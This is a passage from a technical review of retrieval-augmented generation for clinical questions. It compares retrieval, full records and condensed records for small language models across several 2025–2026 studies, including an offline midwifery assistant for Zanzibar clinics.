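To find where each method failed, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash sort the 185 EHRNoteQA questions with long records into types. On the 41 questions about changes over time or the order of events, the full record did better on 22 and retrieval on 15, a split at least this uneven being likely to occur by chance about a third of the time. On the 47 questions about discharge instructions, mental state or the general course of an illness, retrieval did better on 29 and the full record on 13, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. A smaller set of difficult cases,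 sorted by hand, showed the same pattern, with the full record ahead on 7 of 10 questions about time. Retrieval did well on questions like how many tablets of a painkiller the patient received, and the full record did well on questions like which operations a patient had and in what order.

Giving a system more of a patient's record may not be enough for it to answer questions that span years. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, retrieval and full-record input reached the same performance ceiling on treatment questions about years of cancer records. Written protocols for clinical reasoning raised performance above that ceiling, but on the longest records they helped only when the system followed them step by step, searching as it went.

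AlMannaa and colleagues also compared passage lengths, which the literature benchmarks rarely do. On EHR-DS-QA, 512-token passages had higher correctness than 1K-token passages or full notes at every record length. For records of 16K to 32K tokens, correctness was 60.9 with 512-token passages, 53.8 with 1K-token passages and 55.2 with full notes. In that range, however, 1K-token passages and full notes scored higher on another measure, which checks whether the answer logically follows from the reference, so the advantage of short passages is not certain.

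Medical training made no measurable difference between the two 7B models. Small and large models did differ when the notes were removed. On questions about radiology reports, with the report withheld, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 and Qwen2.5-32B scored 3.9. The 32B model's BERTScore was only 10.4, which suggests that it mostly left the answer blank, as it should have. AlMannaa and colleagues attribute the 7B model's higher score to memorisation, but the model may have guessed, and a lenient grader may have accepted plausible guesses.

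### Histories longer than the window

*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how small models handle long histories. The study tested four general models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions about 100 patients. The histories are synthetic conversations based on MIMIC records and average about 35,000 tokens. Each model received either the full history, up to its limit, or at most 7,000 tokens of recent sessions, retrieved passages or retrieved facts. To produce the facts, a 4-billion-parameter model reduced each session to at most ten statements. The table shows accuracy in percent on the 714 questions that can be answered from the history.

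| Reader | Window (tokens) | Full history | Recent sessions | Retrieved passages | Retrieved facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32K | 7.0 | 56.9 | 67.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32K | 56.9 | 40.8 | 64.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 128K | 52.1 | 35.2 | 51.5 | 41.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 128K | 63.3 | 44.5 | 64.3 | 47.8 |

On average, models scored 17 points higher with retrieved passages than with the full history, but most of that gap comes from Mistral, which gave a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions with the full history. Without Mistral, the gap is under three points. The two models with 128K windows did about equally well either way, while Qwen3-8B gained 7.4 points from retrieval. The median history is about 34,000 tokens and does not fit in Qwen's window, so overflow probably explains much of its gain. Overflow cannot fully explain Mistral's result, since Qwen has the same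 window and did not have this problem with invalid answers.

A simple system that cut the oldest text first would keep the recent sessions. With these sessions, accuracy was 70% to 92% when the evidence lay within the last two sessions and 32% to 54% when it lay more than 20 sessions back. All the methods did poorly on the 286 questions with a false premise, and the models recognised it in only 15% of cases with the full history and 29% with retrieved passages.

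### Better ranking and the answers it produced

Ali and colleagues tested whether a better ranking of one patient's notes leads to better answers. They collected the notes of 200 weight-loss surgery patients and removed 7,925 duplicate passages, which left 71,289, or about 356 per patient. Word matching and vector search each retrieved up to 30 passages from the patient's notes. In the baseline, a weighted form of reciprocal rank fusion chose the top ten. In the other condition, a MedCPT model that reads the question and a passage together rescored all the retrieved passages. Qwen3-8B then answered 1,000 questions, each written from one known passage.

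| Measure | Fused ranking | With reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage in the top ten | 46.6% | 60.6% |
| Answers graded correct | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| Correct, open questions | 49.6% | 51.8% |
| Correct, short factual questions | 40.0% | 45.4% |

Ali and colleagues stress that answers improved much less than retrieval, which is roughly what their own data predict. With reranking, the model answered 63.4% of questions correctly when the source passage was in the prompt and 25.9% when it was not. Adding the source passage to the prompt for another 14% of the questions should therefore raise accuracy by about 0.14 × 37.5, or 5.3 points. The measured gain was 3.8 points, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 6.5.

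After reranking, 514 answers were still wrong. The source passage was missing from the prompt for 292 of them and present for the other 222, so both search and reading need work. Some of the 222 may be marking errors, because Qwen3-8B also graded the answers and no person checked the questions or the grades. Some questions counted as search misses may have had the needed fact in the prompt anyway, since a copied note can contain the same fact as the source passage. This would help explain why the model answered 25.9% of the questions counted as misses correctly, against about 6% with no notes.

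Reranking ran without a graphics card, so a hospital could add it cheaply. But it can only reorder the passages the search found, and the source passage was not among them for 22.2% of the questions.

### Condensing a surgical record

A system can condense a record before the model reads it instead of selecting parts of it. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LiteMedDoc, which uses Llama 3.1 8B to draft the account of a patient's stay for the discharge summary. Fixed rules first cut the records of coronary bypass patients, typically 3,000 to 6,000 words long, to roughly 1,800 to 2,300 words. The rules sort events into before, during and after the operation. They keep when each drug was started and stopped and when a result became abnormal or returned to normal, and drop the daily repetitions in between.

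Gao and colleagues scored the drafts for 403 test cases against the physicians' own summaries. BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words, rose from 1.77 with the raw record to 5.27 with the condensed one. Adding summaries of similar earlier patients raised the score to 12.80 with the condensed record, but did not help with the raw record, where the score was 1.71. Llama 3.1 has a 128K-token window, so overflow does not explain this difference.

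The full system, which also used an optimised prompt, scored 13.90 overall but much less on long records.

| Length of the original record | Cases | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3,000 words | 86 | 21.08 | 32.48 | 45.53 |
| 3,001 to 5,000 words | 237 | 14.02 | 29.87 | 39.60 |
| More than 5,000 words | 80 | 5.94 | 11.05 | 29.10 |

Gao and colleagues point out that long records usually belong to patients with complications, whose cases are harder to summarise. Heavier condensing may also contribute to the drop, since cutting 3,000 words to 1,800 keeps 60% of the text, while cutting 6,000 to 2,300 keeps 38%. Scoring the raw long records separately would show how much of the drop comes from the condensing.

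Fifteen heart surgeons rated ten of the drafts an average of 3.56 out of 5 for correctness. Of the 35 ratings of 1 or 2, 26 concerned the number of days since the operation. When Gao and colleagues checked the timeline, the drafts were right in all ten cases and the physicians' notes were wrong in four. Retrieval systems also search physicians' notes, so they can find and repeat such errors.

These results are only indirect evidence about answering questions. Every summary of a bypass patient covers the same topics, so developers can decide in advance what to keep, but a question may concern any detail. Applied to the record of the woman with failing kidneys, similar rules might keep the date her eGFR first became abnormal and drop the later fall to 27, because the result was abnormal throughout. The summary could still be good, but it would not answer the doctor's question about metformin.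 As with the compressed passages described earlier, the omission would barely lower the overlap scores.

The test of retrieved facts by Akinrele and colleagues is a more direct check, because the models answered questions from condensed text. With the same limit of 7,000 tokens, all four models scored 10 to 17 points lower on the answerable questions when given facts instead of the original passages. A stronger model might have extracted better facts. But small models that benefit from a condensed record when writing a summary may still lose the details needed to answer questions.

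### What broke in a working hospital system

Çinar-Koraş and colleagues built ACIE, which fills in forms from patients' records at the Essen hospital and cites a passage for every value. Clinical documents mix prose, tables and form fields, and cutting them up produced many short fragments with little information. Vector search tends to favour such fragments. A line that says only "Kidney function:" can match a question about kidneys better than the paragraph with the result. The developers therefore multiplied each similarity score by a factor that depends on the passage's length ℓ in characters:

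p = min(ℓ / 40, 1) × 2/3 + 1/3

The 16-character line's similarity of 0.90 is multiplied by 0.6, which lowers it to 0.54, so a full paragraph with a similarity of 0.60 now ranks above it. Each document is also split twice, into larger passages for searching and smaller ones for citing.

The first version of the system searched once and narrowed the results by date, document category or hospital visit. It failed because those labels were often missing or wrong. In the current version, the model searches repeatedly, previews documents and opens the ones that look useful.

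Physicians checked 7,326 values for 99 lymphoma patients and accepted 96.5%. They accepted 98.6% of fields with fixed categories, but 84.3% of dates and 79.8% of tables, such as a timeline of treatments. Of the 93 rejected date fields, the system had left about 61 empty although a date existed, and in the others it had often chosen the wrong event. The rejected tables had missing or extra rows, or missing or guessed dates. Dates and tables both depend on working out a sequence of events, as do the questions about time on which retrieval did worse in the test by AlMannaa and colleagues. Çinar-Koraş and colleagues did not run a simpler system on the same patients, so the effect of repeated searching is unknown.

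### Where small readers are missing

Tests on literature and exam questions rarely require finding the newest of several identical-looking paragraphs. Tests on patient records do, but they provide little evidence about readers with a 2,048-token window. The estimates in the table assume four characters or three quarters of a word per token.

| Test | Smallest reader | Text given to the reader (tokens) |
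|---|---|---|
| AlMannaa and colleagues | HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | 2,560 for five passages |
| Akinrele and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Up to 7,000 |
| Ali and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 4,000 |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | About 2,400 to 3,100 |
| Çinar-Koraş and colleagues | Qwen 3.6 with 35 billion parameters | Varies with the search |

None of the amounts listed would fit in such a window, even without the question and answer. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B is the only medical model in the table. With the room left in the first section's worked example, MedAlpaca or Meditron-7B could take two of the 512-token passages. For a question that compares two hospital stays, the top two passages would then have to be the right one from each stay. In the test by Ali and colleagues, even the top ten missed the single source passage for 39% of the questions.

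## Expert review and evaluations of complete systems

Software or another language model scored most of the answers in the tests described so far. Clinicians who read every passage and every sentence of an answer can also find the step where it went wrong. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical annotators did this for 200 questions. The paper's revision of 4 December 2026 tests a remedy on nine models instead of two.

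Half of the questions came from patients on an online consultation platform, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question had a list of "must-have" statements, the facts that an adequate answer has to contain. For the patient questions, clinicians had already marked these statements in physicians' answers. For the exam-style questions, GPT-4o picked them out of expert explanations, and a medical student who checked 293 statements agreed with 80.9% of its choices.

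The MedCPT retriever searched MedRAG's library, to which Kim and colleagues had added 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B then answered every question with and without the top 16 passages. Nine medical students compared the passages and citations with the must-have statements. Nine residents or clinical fellows judged the 800 answers without knowing which model wrote them or whether it had seen passages. The 18 reviewers made 80,482 annotations in total.

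### Most retrieved passages were irrelevant

Only 21.8% of the passages supported any must-have statement, even partly. That averages about 3.5 of the 16 passages per question, but for 31% of the questions none was relevant. Together, the 16 passages covered only about a third of the must-have statements. The search found no relevant passages for 37% of the exam-style questions and 25% of the patients' questions. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the long case descriptions in exam questions, whose many details can mislead a retriever.

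The first-ranked passage was irrelevant for 82% of the exam-style questions and 63% of the patients' questions. A model with room for only one passage would therefore have had no useful passage for nearly three quarters of all the questions. The definition of relevance is strict, since a passage that correctly explains a disease counts as irrelevant if it has none of the must-have facts. But such a passage would be little help to a model that needs those facts.

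### How the two models used the passages

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.2% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.6% | 27.5% |
| References that matched no retrieved passage | 10.2% | 37.8% |
| Answers without any factual error, no passages | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers without any factual error, 16 passages | 62.0% | 38.5% |
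| Correct statements among those citing a relevant passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Correct statements among those citing an irrelevant passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |

Both models chose passages about twice as well as random citation, which would give 21.8%. Part of the remaining error comes from the search, because any citation is wrong when none of the 16 passages is relevant. Llama's low recall is harder to attribute to the search, as it left out almost three quarters of the relevant passages it was given. It also cited many references that were not among the retrieved passages. Annotators searched online for a sample of these and could not find 77.2%, and many had invented titles or authors.

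Factual accuracy fell by 12 answers out of 200 for GPT-4o and by two for Llama. Annotators who judged the same statements agreed only moderately, so Llama's change could easily be noise and GPT-4o's is suggestive at best. The link between irrelevant citations and errors is also uncertain, because questions on which the search fails may be harder in other ways.

The evidence of harm is firmer for completeness, because Kim and colleagues could compare the same must-have statements in answers with and without passages. When no passage supported a statement, Llama included it 51.3% of the time without retrieval and 44.8% of the time with it. The passages apparently led the model to leave out facts it would otherwise have stated. When a passage supported a statement and Llama cited that passage, coverage rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of retrieval, since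 a model is more likely to cite a passage when it has used a fact from it. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with smaller changes.

Overflow had no part in this, since 16 passages of average length take only about 3,500 tokens.

### A better query and a trained filter

Kim and colleagues then changed two steps. Like Sohn and colleagues, they had the reader first write an answer without passages and then searched with that answer, after removing its reference list. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as a filter that outputs yes or no for whether a passage contains evidence for the question. They trained it on the 3,200 question-passage pairs that the medical students had labelled, 16 for each of the 200 questions. The filter checks the top 256 passages and passes on the highest-ranked ones it accepts. If it accepts none, the reader answers without passages.

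In cross-validation, which tests a model on questions held back from its training, the filter reached an F1 score of 0.623. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted passages that are relevant, with recall, the share of relevant passages that the filter accepts. Accepting every passage would score 0.36 on these data. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.521 and GPT-4o 0.442, so training on 3,200 labels was enough for a small model to score well above a much larger one. The filter still makes many mistakes. If its precision and recall were equal, then out of 100 passages with 22 relevant ones, it would accept 14 relevant and eight irrelevant passages and reject the other eight relevant ones.

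The table shows average accuracy in percent on five sets of exam questions that Kim and colleagues had not used to build the system. Each reader got up to 32 passages.

| Reader | No passages | Ordinary RAG | New query and filter | Change from no passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 | +3.1 |
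| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 | −1.0 |

Ordinary RAG lowered the scores of six of the nine readers. The improved system beat ordinary RAG for all nine, but the two strongest readers still did better with no passages. Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 6.6 points has a confidence interval of 4.6 to 8.6, or 2 points either way, so the gains of about a point elsewhere in the table, including that of MedGemma-27B, the only medical model, may be chance.

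For Llama-3.1-8B, the filter alone added 1.8 points to ordinary RAG and the new query alone added 2.7. Together they added 4.5, exactly the sum, which suggests that they fix different faults. On 1,278 published cases from the JAMA medical journals, the improved system raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points over no retrieval, but GPT-5.4 lost a point. On 2,019 hospital dermatology records, Llama's first-listed diagnosis with the improved system matched a documented one 54.7% of the time, 10.5 points more often than without passages.

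Filtered passages improve accuracy even in a short prompt. Averaged over MedQA, MedMCQA, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.0% without passages, 68.8% with at most four filtered passages and 70.5% with at most 32. Four passages of average length fit in a 2,048-token window along with a question. The model scored 64.5% with four unfiltered passages found with the original question.

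Choosing those four passages takes a lot of computing, though. Each filter call would include a 195-token passage and 250 tokens of instructions and question, so an 8-billion-parameter model would process about 114,000 tokens over 256 calls. This is feasible on a hospital server but not on a clinic tablet.

### An assistant that runs without a connection

Zanzibar's government clinics cannot rely on an internet connection, and nurses there often do a midwife's work with only basic midwifery training. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an Android application that answers their clinical questions entirely on the device. Its library has 63,650 passages from 87 documents, including guidelines from the World Health Organization and Britain's NICE, field manuals and Tanzanian national protocols. An embedding model with 300 million parameters finds the three passages closest to the question. Google's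 Gemma 4 E4B, a general-purpose model with about 4 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits each, then writes an answer with numbered citations.

Ren limits the prompt and answer together to 4,096 tokens, about 900 below the length at which the reader starts repeating asterisks instead of answering. This happens because the software by default calculates attention (the step that weighs each token against the others) with 16-bit numbers on the tablet's graphics processor, which loses too much precision beyond about 5,000 tokens. The same prompt fails in the same way every time. It gives normal text on the main processor, which uses 32-bit numbers, and on the graphics processor when Ren forces it to use 32 bits. Forcing 32 bits made answers 21% to 34% slower with 10 to 15 passages.

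The software caps prompts at 4,096 tokens. The model itself can handle more, but the cap has the same effect as a small context window. With 20 passages, the prompts for eight of the 18 test questions exceeded the cap, and the software rejected them.

The instructions also take up part of the context window. MAM-AI's are about 640 words, or roughly 850 tokens, while this report's first worked example assumed 100. With 150 tokens for the question and 512 for the answer, a 4,096-token limit leaves room for 13 passages of 195 tokens or five of 512. A 2,048-token window would hold two 195-token passages or one 512-token passage.

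What keeps MAM-AI to three passages is waiting time. The application uses the main processor unless the user chooses otherwise, because graphics processors on cheaper devices may not run it reliably. On a fast tablet, the main processor took about 13 seconds to produce the first word with no passages and about 55 seconds with 15. If the time rises evenly, then for k passages

seconds to the first word ≈ 13 + 2.8 × k

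and writing the answer takes another 14 to 23 seconds. The median total was about 43 seconds with three passages. Beyond about five, it exceeded the one-minute limit that Ren had set. On the graphics processor, an answer took about 19 seconds with three passages and 24 with 15. At 2.8 seconds per passage, the filtering step that Kim and colleagues designed would keep a nurse waiting for about 12 minutes, even with this smaller model.

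### Better search did not improve the answers

Ren tested the system on 312 primary-care cases written by nurses in Kenya. The main measure was key-fact recall, the share of the facts in an expert's answer that the system's answer also gives, with half credit for a partial mention. OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b scored the answers. The table compares the reader without passages, with passages from an older embedding model, Gecko, and with passages from the current embedding model.

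| Prompt | No passages | Older search | Current search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.178 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| Current instructions | 0.328 | 0.268 | 0.279 |

The current search finds many more relevant passages than the older one, but recall hardly changed. Under both sets of instructions, the reader did best with no passages. The current instructions require it to give first-line treatment before advising referral. This cut the share of evasive answers ("see a doctor") from 32.7% to 3.2% and roughly doubled recall. Under the current instructions, retrieval lowered the score by 0.049, which is more than the difference between two runs of the same setup (0.139 and 0.126).

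Ren also fine-tuned two rerankers on about 159,000 graded question-passage pairs. On the benchmark, they raised the share of the top three passages that were relevant from 0.485 to between 0.72 and 0.79. On the Kenyan cases, that share rose to no more than 0.28, and recall stayed at 0.12.

From these results, Ren concludes that search on the device is "essentially solved" and that the small reader is the weak link. The first half of that conclusion comes mostly from a benchmark that favours the search. Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, explains that a language model wrote each of its 3,185 questions from a single passage in the library. Such questions tend to share the passage's wording, which helps a retriever that compares meanings. Another model graded how useful each passage was:

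grade = topic × (content + guidance + focus)

Topic is scored 0 or 1 and the others from 0 to 2, so grades range from 0 to 6. For a question about alternative doses of iron and folic acid, a footnote with the exact substitute tablet got 6, and a remark about the cost of the tablets got 0.

On this benchmark, 78% of the top three passages had a grade of at least 3, the threshold for some useful content. On the Kenyan cases, only 40% did, and the average grade was 2.13. The reader therefore received about 1.2 useful passages per case and 1.8 that were mostly noise. The top 20 results from seven retrievers, combined, included a relevant passage for 96.5% of the cases, but the reader on the tablet receives only three passages from one retriever.

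So the passages could have caused the failure, as well as the reader model. This could be tested directly by giving the model the best available passages for the Kenyan cases and measuring key-fact recall again. Ren ran an oracle test, but on other questions and with a different measure.

### Faithful answers with missing facts

In the oracle test, the reader answered 2,989 questions from the benchmark, each with up to three passages graded 5 or 6. One model flagged answers that seemed to go beyond the passages, and GPT-5 classified the flagged answers. Ren counted only contradictions and unsupported additions as unfaithful. Across the three sets of instructions Ren tried, 2.6% to 3.6% of Gemma 4's answers were unfaithful. The rate was 6.3% to 6.7% for Gemma 3n, an older model of the same size, and 1.0% to 3.7% for Qwen3.5-397B, which is about a hundred times larger.

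The low rate is probably an underestimate, because GPT-5 read only the flagged answers. When Ren had it check 50 unflagged answers per setup and extrapolated, the rate for the current instructions rose to 23.1%. Ren rejects this figure, with some reason. The check counted correct medical detail as unsupported whenever it was missing from the three passages, and the same method would give the largest model, which wrote the longest answers, an unfaithfulness rate of 96%. The true rate for Gemma 4 probably lies between the two figures.

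Faithfulness is also a weak measure of how well the reader uses the passages. A response that omits the dose or declines to answer counts as faithful because it invents nothing. A reader can therefore score well while failing to extract what the nurse needs, and Pandey's finding that small models often ignore even an oracle passage suggests this could happen.

Faithfulness may even explain part of the loss on the Kenyan cases, because a reader that keeps closely to three passages lacking the key facts may omit facts it would have given from its own training. Kim and colleagues measured this kind of omission in Llama-3.1-8B.

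Ren chose Gemma 4 for its caution. With the current instructions and live retrieval, Gemma 3n had higher recall (0.351), but the grading model marked 11 of its answers as dangerous, compared with one of Gemma 4's. One dangerous answer gave a tenth of the right penicillin dose for syphilis. Larger reader models were more helpful and safer. Without passages, models of around 30 billion parameters reached a recall of about 0.47, but they are too large for the tablet.

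### Two questions about the same patient

Ren uses two nearly identical questions to show how much the passages can matter. Both ask for the recommended treatment for a 20-year-old woman in the second trimester of her first pregnancy, but her condition is "severe nausea" in one and "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy, in the other.

For "severe nausea", the search found a textbook section on managing the condition. It lists promethazine, prochlorperazine, metoclopramide and corticosteroids, as well as the urine tests, blood tests and scan that the woman needs. The other two passages came from a guideline on milder nausea, and one of them suggested ginger. The answer named all the drugs and tests.

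For "hyperemesis gravidarum", the search found the same textbook's definition of the condition instead. It also returned an exercise for midwifery students to find out the treatment, and a general management passage from another book with the phrase "an antiemetic will be given". The answer repeated that phrase without naming a drug.

Ren describes the first answer as specific and the second as vague, but only the second advises intravenous fluids, a basic part of treating the condition, and thiamine, a vitamin that protects the brain after prolonged vomiting. Each answer reproduced the strengths and gaps of its passages, so a nurse who read only one would have missed part of the treatment.

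The first answer also copied the textbook's mistake of listing prochlorperazine and metoclopramide as antihistamines. The second answer cited the students' exercise as its source for the steroid prednisolone, although the information came from the management passage.

Rewriting the question in the library's terms might bring up the right section more often, but would require an extra model call on a slow device. Removing exercises from the library would add no computation when a question arrives. MAM-AI did not test compression, which might have let the system use passages on both the drugs and the fluids without a longer wait.

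### Why a similarity cutoff could not decide

If retrieval sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, the system could use passages only when they look good enough. The signal that takes the least extra computation is the similarity score, which the search has already produced. Ren tested how well this score separates relevant from irrelevant passages using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant passage scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On 6,228 graded passages for the Kenyan cases, the AUC was 0.72, below the 0.80 that Ren takes as the minimum for a usable cutoff.

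The consequences are easier to see with 1,000 passages, of which about 200 would be highly relevant (graded 5 or 6).

| Minimum similarity | Passages kept | Highly relevant ones kept | Highly relevant ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 700 | 180 | 20 |
| 0.55 | 360 | 125 | 75 |
| 0.60 | 110 | 45 | 155 |

A low cutoff keeps hundreds of poor passages, while a high one discards most of the good passages and still keeps more poor ones than good. The middle row corresponds to an F1 score of 0.445. The trained filter by Kim and colleagues scored 0.623 with a similar share of relevant passages, though on different questions and with human labels. A filter that reads the passage can evidently do better than a score that measures only closeness.

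Finding relevant passages is only a proxy for the real aim, predicting when passages will improve the answer. In Ren's test on 300 questions, the similarity score predicted whether retrieval would help no better than chance (AUC 0.50). A perfect rule for when to use passages would have raised recall from 0.297 to 0.354. Ren used Gemma 3n with the original instructions, so the result may differ for Gemma 4 with the current ones.

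Okenla, Maurice and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, used stricter checks than a similarity cutoff. Their assistant for mothers and health workers in Nigeria runs on a phone with Gemma 4 E2B, a reader model about half the size of MAM-AI's. Its library has 21,673 clinically reviewed questions and answers. Fixed rules check whether a passage fits the question's topic, stage of pregnancy or infancy, timing and country. The search returns at most two passages and may return none. The researchers compared answers with and without passages on 74 questions for which the search had found at least one acceptable passage.

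With passages, 11 answers improved, 52 were about the same and 11 got worse. Okenla and colleagues traced four of the 11 worse answers to the passages and found no clear cause for the other seven. Average scores were better with retrieval once they excluded those four, but removing failures after seeing them biases the comparison. This independent test, which used a different library and search method, also found no clear average benefit.

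### Whether retrieval is worth keeping

Ren keeps retrieval in MAM-AI despite the lower recall, mainly because a nurse can check a cited answer against the guideline page. This helps when the reader model is small and makes mistakes, but only if the citations are right. The prednisolone example shows that they can be wrong, and in the expert review more than half of the passages cited by GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B were irrelevant. On a tablet, the application could show the cited passage beside each sentence, so that a nurse would notice a mismatch without searching for the page.

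The second reason is that retrieval can supply local protocols. A reader's training text, mostly from elsewhere, may not cover which drug a Zanzibar clinic stocks or which dose the national guideline sets. Ren's tests don't measure how much this helps, because the Kenyan cases don't involve Zanzibar's protocols. A set of questions whose answers appear only in the Tanzanian documents would measure the benefit directly.

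Retrieval is most clearly useful for information that a model has had little chance to learn. In *Two-Layer Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework...* (Das et al., 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model used drug users' online posts to answer clinicians' questions about ketamine and xylazine, an animal sedative that has spread through the US supply of illegal opioids. The model summarised the top 50 posts separately and then merged the summaries, a form of map-reduce. Twenty-one reviewers gave its answers and GPT-4's the same median scores for coverage and coherence, 5 out of 5. The study included no comparison without retrieval, but a model without the posts could hardly report what users had said in them.

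The share of harmful answers was about 16% with or without passages, which doesn't support Ren's further argument that a reader grounded in sources is less likely to invent advice. Ren also found 16 questions for which two retrieved passages conflicted. For example, one manual advises repeating emergency contraception if the patient vomits within three hours, while a WHO guideline sets the limit at two hours for the same kind of pill. The reader gets both passages, and the prompt doesn't indicate which one the clinic follows.

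On balance, there is a strong case for keeping retrieval for questions about local rules or recent changes, but a weak one for general clinical cases, where MAM-AI lost about 15% of its recall. A system might avoid this loss and still provide citations if it answered first and then searched for a page that supports or contradicts the answer, but neither Ren nor Okenla and colleagues tried this.

### Judges, devices and users

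Language models produced nearly all of MAM-AI's scores. To check the main judge model, Ren compared it with physicians on 6,853 judgements from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with physician-written marking criteria. Its labels matched 84.0% of the physicians' "met" labels but only 67.9% of their "not met" labels, so it marked as met about a third of the criteria that physicians had marked as not met. No clinician reviewed MAM-AI's answers. Another language model rechecked the ones marked dangerous, and Ren states that clinicians still need to review those findings.

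The comparison between setups is probably more reliable than the scores, because the same judge marked every setup. Feng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, which used 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Model judges differed systematically from physicians but generally chose the same tool as the best. Retrieval could still be a harder case, because a judge that rewards general completeness may undervalue an answer that keeps to a short local protocol.

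Ren measured speed on a single tablet, a recent high-end model with 16 gigabytes of memory. Cheaper devices may be about half as fast, which would lengthen the 43-second answer to nearly a minute and a half. The 43-second figure is itself a low estimate, because the timing runs used the original instructions, which produce shorter answers. Ren did not measure battery use or the slowdown from heat over a shift. Most of the quality tests ran on a server, although the tablet's answers were at least as good in a check without retrieval.

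The application works only in English, but most of its intended users speak Swahili. Ren withdrew an earlier bilingual version because nobody had tested its safety. A funding delay prevented the planned study with nurse-midwives, so it is unknown how they would phrase their questions, whether they would open the cited pages, and whether they would wait 43 seconds for an answer with a patient in the room.
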